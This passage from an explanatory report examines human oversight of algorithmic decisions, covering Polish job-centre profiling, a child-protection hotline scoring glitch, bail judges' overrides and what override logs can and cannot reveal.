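Moving someone from profile III to profile II would also have created more work, because counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that a big advantage of profile III was "I don't have to take care of them", which left more time for people she could help. The move could also hurt the job centre's employment figures, and centres with better figures received extra money that they could pay out as staff bonuses. A manager at one centre openly told employees to "pick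 raisins" by giving training to motivated people from profile I, who were likely to find work anyway.

A counsellor who wrongly accepted a profile, by contrast, had much less reason to expect trouble. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and one told the researchers that he did not know his profile or even what the profiles were. Some people complained through the administrative courts, but there was no separate appeal against a profile. The labour minister defended the lack of an appeal before Poland's Constitutional Tribunal by arguing that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation. People could ask for a new profile, but that would not necessarily show whether the first had been wrong.

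### Disagreement that never reached the log

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it, which they could do because they supplied most of the information it used. The low override rate therefore did not mean that counsellors accepted the algorithm's judgement in more than 99 percent of cases.

The interview gave them plenty of room. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the counsellor had to choose from 22 answers. Neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, although both came up repeatedly. Counsellors described three ways of dealing with a homeless jobseeker:

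- They ticked whichever answer seemed closest. One counsellor chose "too much competition" when the main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" when it was personal hygiene.
- They asked further questions to find a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health.
- They made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

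Conditional answers depended just as much on the counsellor's judgement. Another question asked what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances, with options including moving house, working abroad and commuting more than an hour and a half each way. Many people would do these things only for the right pay. The form had no space for conditions, so the counsellor had to decide whether "yes, if the pay is good" counted as readiness.

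Suppose a jobseeker gives that answer about commuting, and the counsellor expects a "no" to put her in profile III. He thinks she needs a training course available in profile II. If he records a "no" and then changes the profile, he has to write a justification, and the software registers the change. If he ticks the commuting box instead and her score crosses the cut-off, the software proposes profile II and he accepts it. She gets access to the same help either way, but in the second case the record shows that he agreed with the software.

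Workarounds did not always benefit the jobseeker. Counsellors who steered homeless people into profile III cut them off from nearly all support without having to record a reason. Some counsellors also skipped questions because they thought they already knew the answers. They might conclude that someone who had rejected a few job offers lacked motivation, when the person had other reasons for refusing or their circumstances had since changed.

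The record does not show how much disagreement counsellors hid in this way. Many were making the best of a badly designed form, and a counsellor who chose the nearest answer for a homeless man was not necessarily trying to change his profile. But the count of changed profiles leaves out every workaround, so a job centre where staff quietly resisted the tool could report the same rate of changes as one where staff accepted its profiles without thinking.

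The ministry learned more about staff opinion by surveying 327 job centres between 21 March and 11 April 2016. According to the government bill that later abolished the scheme, 44.6 percent answered that profiling did not help them direct support better. AlgorithmWatch makes a slightly stronger claim about the same evaluation, that 44 percent found profiling useless in their daily work, and adds that 80 percent thought the system should change. These figures are not directly comparable with the override rate, because the survey counted job centres rather than cases, and an office can find profiling useless while regarding most individual profiles as harmless. Still, the override rate alone would not have shown this dissatisfaction.

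The scheme ended mainly because of a legal defect that had little to do with how counsellors used it. In judgment K 53/16 (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously held that parliament should have set the rules on collecting jobseekers' data in a statute, instead of leaving them to a ministerial regulation. It allowed the provision to remain in force for another 12 months. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The government cited both the ruling and the survey when it proposed abolition, and parliament repealed profiling in an Act of 26 April 2019. Kuba and Staszewska point out that a repeal on formal grounds leaves a future government free to try profiling again.

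### Four sources of pressure

Earlier research on oversight focused on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this research neglected caseworkers' work setting. Using the Polish case, she identifies four groups of factors that shape oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The evidence from the job centres fits these groups roughly as follows.

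| Group | Polish example | Likely effect on a counsellor who doubts a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry wanted an advisory tool and also more standardised decisions | The counsellor cannot tell whether a change will look like good judgement or disobedience |
| Organisation | 234 people per counsellor, interviews of about five minutes, supervisors who might object | The counsellor has little time to form a view and some reason to keep quiet about it |
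| Professionalism | Some counsellors explained the questions and probed the answers, while others read them aloud or skipped them | Those who treat the interview as their own assessment have a view to set against the score |
| Technology | A compulsory text box and a warning for changes only, and answer lists with gaps | The software makes open disagreement slow and visible, and quiet adjustment easy |

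These factors can reinforce one another. Filling in a text box is a minor nuisance for someone with 40 clients and a supportive manager, but a serious obstacle for someone with 234 clients and a manager who dislikes exceptions. These factors also help explain why staff in different towns used the same software so differently. Local managers decided how to apply the ministry's mixed message, and some job centres had far worse staff shortages than others.

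Many Polish counsellors already questioned the score, and more training in scepticism would not have changed their five-minute interviews or the compulsory justification. Such training might help where counsellors approve profiles because they trust the score too much.

The Polish evidence cannot show how much each factor mattered. No group of job centres tried the software without the text box or the warning, so there is nothing to compare the 0.58 percent with. Some of the agreement was probably genuine, particularly where the profile made little difference because the job centre had no money for programmes. In the emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues, which did isolate the effect of effort, workers who had to type in a correction rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. But those workers had to enter only one figure, and they had no supervisor to worry about.

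### Why agreement is the safer choice

A simple calculation can express the pressure on a doubtful reviewer. As before, *q* is the chance that the output is wrong. Let *B* be the penalty to the reviewer of being blamed for a wrong decision, and let *E* be the burden of explaining an override. A wrong approval leads to blame with probability *a*, and a wrong override with probability *o*.

Approving costs the reviewer *qaB* on average. Overriding costs *E* + (1 − *q*)*oB*, because the reviewer must write the explanation whether or not the override turns out to be right. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice for the reviewer only when

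*q* > (*E*/*B* + *o*) / (*a* + *o*).

In a made-up example, an office checks overrides closely and approvals seldom, so reviewers are blamed for 20 percent of wrong overrides and 2 percent of wrong approvals. For the reviewer, writing an explanation for an override is a hundredth as bad as being blamed. The threshold for overriding is then 0.21 divided by 0.22, so a reviewer who thinks only of their own position should approve unless they are at least about 95 percent sure that the output is wrong.

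The applicant would want a much lower threshold, only 25 percent if a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong grant. When the chance of error is between 25 and 95 percent, the best decision for the applicant conflicts with the safest one for the caseworker.

If the effort of explaining an override outweighs the expected blame for approving an output that is certainly wrong (*E* greater than *aB*), the threshold rises above 100 percent, so even a reviewer who is completely sure that the output is wrong is personally better off approving it. With the same made-up numbers, this happens once the effort exceeds a fiftieth of the blame. If the office asked for the same explanation for both choices and examined both equally often, the effort would cancel out and the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

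Real reviewers also care about the people in front of them, which is presumably why half of the Polish counsellors had changed a profile despite the trouble. Someone who wants to help but also wants to avoid that trouble will look for an easier way, and ticking a different answer takes no more effort than ticking the original one. Offices that make overrides difficult can therefore expect more workarounds as well as more agreement with the system.

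It can be reasonable to make people justify an override, because caseworkers can depart from a system's advice out of prejudice or favouritism, and a written reason makes this easier to detect. Policymakers in Poland were responding to real complaints about arbitrary choices. When the system shows its reasoning, an approval can also require less explanation because the output already partly explains it. But this argument is weak where the formula is secret, as it was in Poland until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. It also doesn't explain why counsellors didn't have to give reasons for the answers they ticked, which largely determined the profile.

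The EDPS checklist advises offices to analyse every override and also to audit a fixed share of all decisions. An office that did only the first would recreate the Polish imbalance, because staff would know that their decision would always be examined if they disagreed with the system. Adding the audits reduces the problem, but if they covered 10 percent of decisions, any particular approval would still have a 90 percent chance of not being audited.

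Disagreeing with the system is sometimes the safer choice for a reviewer. If a system recommends releasing a prisoner, a parole official who refuses will seldom be blamed for being too cautious, because nobody can observe what the prisoner would have done outside. An official who agrees may have to answer for a new crime. Reviewers who want to protect themselves will lean towards whichever decision hides their mistakes. In the Polish job centres, that usually meant accepting the profile, since someone who missed out on a training course could rarely show that they should have been offered it.

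### Who takes the blame

In theory, oversight of US public benefits systems should mean that the person or organisation in charge has "actual power to intercede", according to the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025). Polish counsellors formally had that power, since the software let them change any profile. If counsellors have enough to lose by using it, the power may mainly make them answerable for results that the ministry largely determined.

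M.C. Elish, one of the two researchers who described the "liability sponge", calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations responsible for it.

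Suppose a Polish counsellor accepted profile III for a man who could have found work after a short course. The ministry had chosen the questions, the points and the proportion of people who would be placed in each group, and had introduced profiling without adding staff. Yet reviewers who asked only who had made the final decision would identify the counsellor. To be fair, they would also need to ask whether five minutes was long enough to notice the mistake and what would have happened to a counsellor who tried to correct it.

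Reviewers can be blamed when a system fails, but most wrong approvals never come to light, so on an ordinary day approving is safe. If a failure becomes a scandal, the people who approved the cases may face severe consequences. The consequences of an override are smaller but come much sooner. The reviewer has to fill in a text box and perhaps have an uncomfortable conversation with a supervisor. A counsellor with a queue outside the door will tend to give more weight to these immediate consequences, particularly if colleagues approve the same kinds of case and can share the blame later.

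The threat of blame makes reviewers more careful only if blame follows ordinary mistakes reasonably often and reviewers have enough time and freedom to avoid those mistakes. Heavier punishment after a rare scandal meets neither condition. It may also encourage reviewers to protect themselves by following the system more closely, because "I followed the recommended profile" is an easier defence than "I thought I knew better".

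Organisations can benefit from this arrangement even if nobody intended it. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms". An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes every decision, then blame that person's judgement when a decision is criticised.

Before Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the Marshal of the Sejm and the Prosecutor General defended the lack of an appeal by arguing that assigning a profile was a technical step that did not finally settle anyone's rights. But the ministry gave counsellors the final say over each profile and told them that the software would register any changes they made. Counsellors had to justify any correction in writing, and the people profiled had no separate way to challenge their profiles.

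## When do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Researchers can tell whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes only in cases where they can show the system was wrong. The Polish scheme provided no such cases, because nobody had worked out what the right profile would have been. A software fault at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania came much closer to providing them.

### A glitch at a child-protection hotline

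Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. A call worker listens to each report, looks up the family in the county's records and decides whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool scores each child's risk of being removed from the home and of being the subject of another hotline call, and displays the highest of these scores in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, a "mandatory" flag appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

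For some time after the launch, database queries that fed the tool wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated each score from the full records and compared it with the score staff had seen. They covered calls up to December 2017 and left out calls the law required the county to investigate, since staff had no choice about those.

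In a later, 2022 version with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted 10,946 referrals after the launch. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and right in the rest. Most errors were small, but the errors removed the flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it.

Staff compensated for many of the scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30 percent of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in the same range. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12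 points too low, staff investigated the highest-risk families about as often as when the flag appeared.

After the launch, staff investigated 71 percent of the highest-risk referrals, up from 58 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. They were therefore using the score, or at least paying more attention to the kind of history it summarised, but they did not let it decide cases for them. The change makes it unlikely that they avoided the score's errors by ignoring it altogether.

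Staff could correct a decision without realising that the tool was broken. A worker who saw a score of 12 and a file full of earlier removals only had to rely on the file instead of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They add that staff might instead have trusted a neat summary and stopped opening the original records.

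### Scores that were too high

The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged referrals and got a supervisor's approval to drop the rest. When the flag was wrong, they investigated 57 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff resisted mistaken flags even though they needed approval to do so.

The later version includes only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. In a group of about that size, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged referrals with similar unflagged ones, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Staff seemed more likely to investigate when a false flag appeared, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to any help for the family. Both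 results are weak signs of automation bias, but neither met the study's standard for statistical significance.

The two comparisons are compatible, because staff may have doubted false flags more than true ones but still investigated some families only because dropping the case meant going to a supervisor.

The glitch also did not affect referrals at random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of a referral's scoring error from its other features. Families whose displayed scores were too low were more likely to need services than families with the same recalculated score and a correct display, so they probably had problems that even a correct score would not have reflected. Some of the reviewers' apparent success in catching errors may therefore be due to how obvious these families' problems were. A few of the recalculated scores also used information that changed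 after the call, such as which adult the county regarded as the perpetrator, although the researchers think this had little effect.

A similar 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues, summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, looked at judges in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but gave lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly too light. The hotline staff, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. Because both groups caught errors in one direction more reliably than in the other, an office that tests its reviewers with only one kind of error could get a misleading result.

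### Smaller gaps between groups

Fogliato and colleagues also found that staff investigated different groups of families at more similar rates than the tool alone would have. After the launch, staff investigated 62 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 53 percent of the others. If the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen those with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. Staff investigated 58 percent of referrals from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of families were poor and 57 percent of those from elsewhere, compared with 65 and 54 percent under the tool alone.

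Staff responded to the score in much the same way regardless of a child's race or poverty, and the smaller gap came from other things they took into account. But the nine-point racial gap was no smaller than before staff had the tool. The comparison also uses the scores staff saw, so the glitch may account for part of the gap under the tool alone. And a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the study could not observe what happened to children whose cases staff never investigated.

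### Teams that decided before they looked

The hotline data contain decisions but not the reasoning behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to that reasoning by analysing verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced its own tool, which used 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child would be removed from the home within two years and gave a score from 1 to 20. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score.

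These teams went through the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached an initial decision before they opened the score. They were then supposed to take the score into account before finalising the decision.

Scores in the middle of the range had little influence. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described mid-range scores as useless. The team had to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 did not point clearly either way. The screen also showed what share of children with each score had later left home, from under 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. Caseworkers could have used these percentages to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, but they discussed only the score.

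Very high and very low scores got more attention. If one matched the team's decision, caseworkers said that it made sense and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with them. When a score clashed with the decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Their explanations fell into three groups:

- The tool gave too much weight to the past. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the earlier concerns.
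- It overreacted to particular risk factors, especially alcohol. Caseworkers thought it could not tell that two parents had been sober for two weeks.
- It lacked context. A team might know that a social worker was already visiting the family, or that the child now lived with a step-parent and not with the parent named in the old allegations.

Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did not use the contents of the new report, so its score could not reflect a fresh injury. Other explanations were based on a misunderstanding of the tool. One caseworker supposed that a score was low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

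The score changed a decision only twice. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate alleged physical abuse. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker persuaded the others that they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about dropping an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already working with the family. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

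This is strong evidence that the teams were not rubber-stamping. It is much weaker evidence about whether they caught mistakes, because nobody established which scores were wrong. A team that explains away every score it disagrees with will reject correct scores along with wrong ones. And if the team makes the same mistake as the tool, it will agree with the score and stop discussing it.

The caseworkers also knew that researchers were filming them, and the recordings come from the tool's first months in one county, which has since updated the tool. A larger randomised trial in the same county, published in 2025 by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, found an effect small enough to be easily missed in the transcripts. According to Eiermann and colleagues, caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to drop low-risk ones.

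### When overriding makes decisions worse

Judges who set bail often depart from the scores they receive, and most of them seem to do worse as a result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk that the defendant would be arrested again before trial. The judges also saw a recommendation, which they could override. By law, they could consider only these two risks, which makes their decisions unusually easy to evaluate.

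A judge may override a recommendation to detain because they believe in releasing more people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the tool would make if it released the same share of defendants. In a made-up example, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 126 of them (18 percent) miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 700 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to 112 such cases (16 percent), the judge's overrides raised the rate by two percentage points.

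Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, and the researchers used this to estimate it. Without that step, their data would have been compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the tool.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

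The remaining 10 percent did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar cases, but seem to have used other information better. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. However, the more accurate group was only about six people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a sample of 62 judges.

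The review describes a different court, where judges outperformed the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reported the first real-world randomised trial of giving judges risk scores. Judges who received the scores followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but across 1,891 cases they made no fewer errors than judges without them. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have been less accurate than these judges and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. Whether overriding the tool helps therefore depends on the quality of the tool as well as the reviewer.

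Overrides can also make decisions more unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to be more lenient towards some groups, such as employed defendants or those of certain ages, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. The tool's influence on these judges also shrank over time, though it would be expected to grow if their attention were fading. The review finds no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, but a judge can ignore a score without having spotted its mistakes.

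### Probation and parole officers

Federal probation officers in the United States use a risk tool to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6 percent of them, nearly always to impose closer supervision. The adjusted risk levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones, even though a supervisor had to approve every override.

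This result needs careful interpretation because slightly more than half of these overrides followed written policies, most of which concerned people convicted of sex offences. An officer who applied such a policy was not claiming to have found a mistake in the score. Officers may also reasonably watch someone more closely because a new offence would be especially serious, even if it is unlikely, and a test based on arrests of any kind counts that as an error. Closer supervision could also have prevented some of the arrests that the officers feared.

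*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about parole officers in Georgia. A tool there gives each person on parole a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision based on it. Among 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were close to a cut-off, officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 and lighter supervision for 941.

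People supervised more strictly than recommended were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. People supervised less strictly than recommended showed no significant difference in rearrests, which suggests that officers saved effort without adding to crime.

The study does not establish that the overrides caused the lower arrest rate. Even if parole officers were assigned at random, they chose whom to override. The people they treated more strictly had served longer sentences and had more violent convictions, but fewer previous arrests for drug and property offences. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked people who were more likely to reoffend, in which case the real benefit would be larger than measured. But given these mixed records, officers could instead have picked people who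 were less likely to reoffend, which could explain the lower arrest rate. And even if stricter supervision did reduce arrests, it might have done the same for people whose scores the officers accepted, so the result does not show that officers had found errors in the tool.

Black people made up 65 percent of those who received stricter overrides, compared with 57 percent of those whose officers followed the recommendation. The researchers treat this as a possible disparity, though differences in criminal records might account for some of it.

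### What makes correction more likely?

The hotline staff, the Douglas County teams and the bail judges all felt free to disagree with a score, but their working conditions differed.

| Condition | Allegheny hotline | Douglas County teams | Bail judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call itself and the county's records | The new report, the family's history and parents' court records | Details of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted |
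| Experience of the task | Many had screened calls before the tool existed | Staff had an established method and a new tool | The court had used risk scores since the mid-2000s |
| Time | No figure available | About 12 minutes per report on average | No figure available |
| Discussion | A supervisor, for flagged cases a worker wanted to drop | The whole team | No evidence of group discussion |
| Freedom to disagree | Free, except that dropping a flagged case needed approval | Free, though one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision | Free |

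None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so most of their causal explanations are plausible but untested. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that access to the original records, time to inspect them and earlier experience without the score probably helped the hotline staff, but they acknowledge that this is untested, since they had no comparison group that lacked any of these.

The evidence is strongest that reviewers catch mistakes when they have information the system lacks. The most accurate bail judges did better than a model built from the same facts the tool used, which suggests that they drew on other information. Less accurate judges had access to the same kinds of information but used it badly, so reviewers also need to be able to tell which parts of it matter.

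In the bail study, accurate and inaccurate judges had served for similar lengths of time, although the accurate ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This comparison does not show whether it helps to have learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after 2016 would catch as many errors, but they cannot answer this with their data.

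No study has directly tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have more time. The Douglas County teams spent about three times as long on a report as most Polish counsellors spent on an interview, but the researchers did not compare hurried meetings with slower ones, or teams with caseworkers working alone. The transcripts show how discussion can help. In both cases where the score changed a decision, one person spoke up and the others reconsidered. But a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator, so having another person in the room isn't always enough.

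Reviewers' freedom to disagree is the factor that has come closest to being properly tested, and the results are mixed. The false flags at the hotline suggest that requiring approval for overrides makes some workers go along with the tool, but 41 cases are too few to be confident. Federal officers needed approval for every override and still made tens of thousands of them. A recommendation can also make one choice safer for the reviewer. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame for a mistake when they could point to a recommendation.

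The kind of mistake probably matters as much as any of these conditions. At the hotline, the tool used wrong facts about a family, and the right ones were available in the county's records. A bail judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has no such record to check and must predict a stranger's behaviour better than the tool does. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish diagnosing something a person could in principle verify from forecasting what someone will do. This difference could explain why call workers corrected so many scores while most judges made things worse, although no study has compared the two kinds of error in the same office.

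Reviewers may also lose some of the advantage of having information the tool lacks. Caseworkers in Douglas County could often point to something in the new report that the tool had not processed. Eiermann and colleagues note that newer AI tools can analyse written descriptions of the allegations and the family. Such a tool would miss less information, but when it misinterpreted a report, reviewers would have fewer separate facts that could reveal the mistake.

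## What does a record of overrides show, and can a process be improved from it?

An override log shows how often reviewers disagreed with a system, but not who was right. Researchers in the bail and child-protection studies could tell good overrides from bad ones because they had other evidence to compare them with, which most offices don't have.

An office that treats the log as a record of mistakes also has to decide who made them. It can count every override as a system error for engineers to fix, or as a reviewer's deviation for a manager to question. Suppose a caseworker grants a benefit that the system proposed to refuse. The same override could appear as a "false refusal" in the engineers' monthly figures and as "non-compliance" in the caseworker's appraisal, although nobody has checked whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit.

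### Half of the possible cases leave no entry

In a made-up example, a system proposes yes or no on 10,000 applications and is wrong on 500. An attentive reviewer corrects 200 of the wrong outputs but also reverses 190 that were right. An inattentive reviewer, given the same applications, corrects 25 and wrongly reverses 19.

| Output | Reviewer | Final decision | In the override log? | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
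|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right | No | 9,310 | 9,481 |
| Right | Overrides | Wrong | Yes | 190 | 19 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong | No | 300 | 475 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Right | Yes | 200 | 25 |

The attentive reviewer's log contains 390 overrides. If the office counts them all as system errors, it gets an error rate of 3.9 percent, which happens to be fairly close to the true rate of 5 percent. But only 200 of the 390 overrides, or 51 percent, corrected real errors. In the other 190, the reviewer reversed a correct output, and the 300 wrong outputs that the reviewer approved are missing from the log. If the office instead counts all the overrides as the reviewer's mistakes, it wrongly includes the 200 that corrected system errors.

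The attentive reviewer leaves 490 wrong final decisions, only ten fewer than the 500 there would have been if the office had accepted every output. The log can't show this, because its number of entries combines corrections and wrong reversals, while the benefit of review is the corrections minus the wrong reversals. With 500 wrong outputs, a reviewer who made 390 overrides could have left as few as 110 wrong decisions or as many as 890.

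When the inattentive reviewer takes over, the recorded error rate falls from 3.9 percent to 0.44 percent. The system hasn't changed, and wrong final decisions have risen slightly, from 490 to 494. An engineer might credit the last software update for the apparent improvement, while a manager who dislikes deviations might credit the new reviewer.

The recorded error rate depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Then

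recorded error rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

For the attentive reviewer, *s* is 40 percent and *f* is 2 percent. For the inattentive reviewer, they are 5 percent and 0.2 percent. An office that knows only the total can't work out the parts. If the system got worse and *p* doubled to 10 percent, the inattentive reviewer's log would show an error rate of only 0.68 percent.

Improving the system can make the log less reliable. Suppose an update cuts the wrong outputs from 500 to 100 in every 10,000, and the attentive reviewer still catches 40 percent of wrong outputs and reverses 2 percent of right ones. The log now contains 40 corrections and 198 wrong reversals, so only 17 percent of the logged overrides correct a real error. An engineer who changed the system to match them would mostly be removing correct behaviour. Review also leaves 258 wrong decisions, where the system alone would have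 left 100.

These figures assume that every case has one right answer and that reversing a wrong output always produces it. When the output is an amount of money, a caseworker may replace a wrong amount with one that is closer but still wrong. Where the law leaves room for judgement, two officials can reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

### Good and bad review can have the same override rate

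A second office might have a much better system, which gets only 50 of 10,000 applications wrong. Its reviewer opens every file, corrects 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly reverses four other outputs. That makes 44 overrides, as many as the inattentive reviewer made in the first office. Both offices would report an override rate of 0.44 percent, but the first would make 494 wrong decisions and the second 14.

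A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment published in 2024, people monitored a system's predictions of how well others had performed and could adjust them. They adjusted 60 percent of the worst quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of the rest. When they adjusted one of the worst predictions, they changed it by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the others, so they would usually have left most of a large error in place.

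Override rates were just as uninformative about the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, since the accurate and inaccurate judges had similar ones.

Setting reviewers a minimum override rate would therefore be a poor way to prevent rubber-stamping. A reviewer in the first office who had to make 390 overrides could pick the cases at random without reading any files. That would correct about 20 wrong outputs but make about 370 right ones wrong, leaving the office with roughly 850 wrong decisions.

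An override rate sets an upper limit on how much reviewers can have changed by openly disagreeing with the system. If they overrode 44 of 10,000 outputs, this can't have prevented more than 44 wrong decisions. That should trouble an agency that advertises human review as its main protection against hundreds of errors. The limit doesn't cover hidden workarounds like those of the Polish counsellors.

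### Outcomes that only a release can reveal

An office could try to check its overrides against what happened later. In parole, this works only for prisoners who are released. If an official releases someone the system recommended keeping in prison, the office can compare the official's judgement with that person's later record. If the official instead refuses parole to someone the system recommended releasing, the office can't observe whether that person would have reoffended. An office that counts overrides as system errors will then record the recommendation as wrong, and no later event can show that it was right.

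This is the problem of one-sided outcomes, which researchers also call selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses it in a short formula. Applied to parole, let *Y\** be 1 if a person would be arrested after release and 0 if not, and let *Z* be 1 if the board releases them and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded outcome is

*Y* = *ZY\**.

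A prisoner whom the board refuses to release therefore gets a 0 whatever they would have done, the same value as someone who was released and stayed out of trouble. An analyst who treats these zeros as real outcomes will train a model to classify everyone the board refused as harmless. If the analyst leaves those people out, the model will learn only from the kinds of people the board was willing to release.

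The resulting uncertainty can be very large. Suppose a board releases 200 of 1,000 applicants and police arrest 60 of them, or 30 percent. If the board had released everyone, the arrest rate could have been anywhere from 6 percent (if none of the other 800 were arrested) to 86 percent (if all of them were). The 2026 paper replaces this range with a single estimate by making two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the board's choice of whom to release was unrelated to their risk. This fails if the board learns something important in an interview. The second is that people with any given set of recorded characteristics had some chance of release, which fails if the board never releases a certain kind of prisoner.

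In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) tested how much this matters in New York. They trained a model to predict arrests using data on 4,168 men whom the parole board released between 2012 and 2015, out of 19,713 people who had hearings. They then checked its predictions for two groups that the board had refused or would probably have refused.

The first check used 6,784 people who had been refused parole but left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall risk of arrest within three years well, but underestimated violent felony arrests, predicting a rate of 9 percent when the actual rate was 11.7 percent. The second check used people released in 2017, when the board became more lenient and its release rate rose from about 20 to 31 percent. The model predicted that 15 percent of them would be arrested within a year, and 17.6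 percent were. If the whole difference came from people whom the board would previously have refused, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted. The predicted rate of violent arrests, 3 percent, was correct.

The refused prisoners were therefore somewhat more dangerous than their records suggested, but not enough for risk to justify the board's decisions. Laqueur and Copus estimate that even if everyone the board refused had been twice as risky as the model predicted, it could have released 49 percent of applicants instead of 20 percent without raising the arrest rate.

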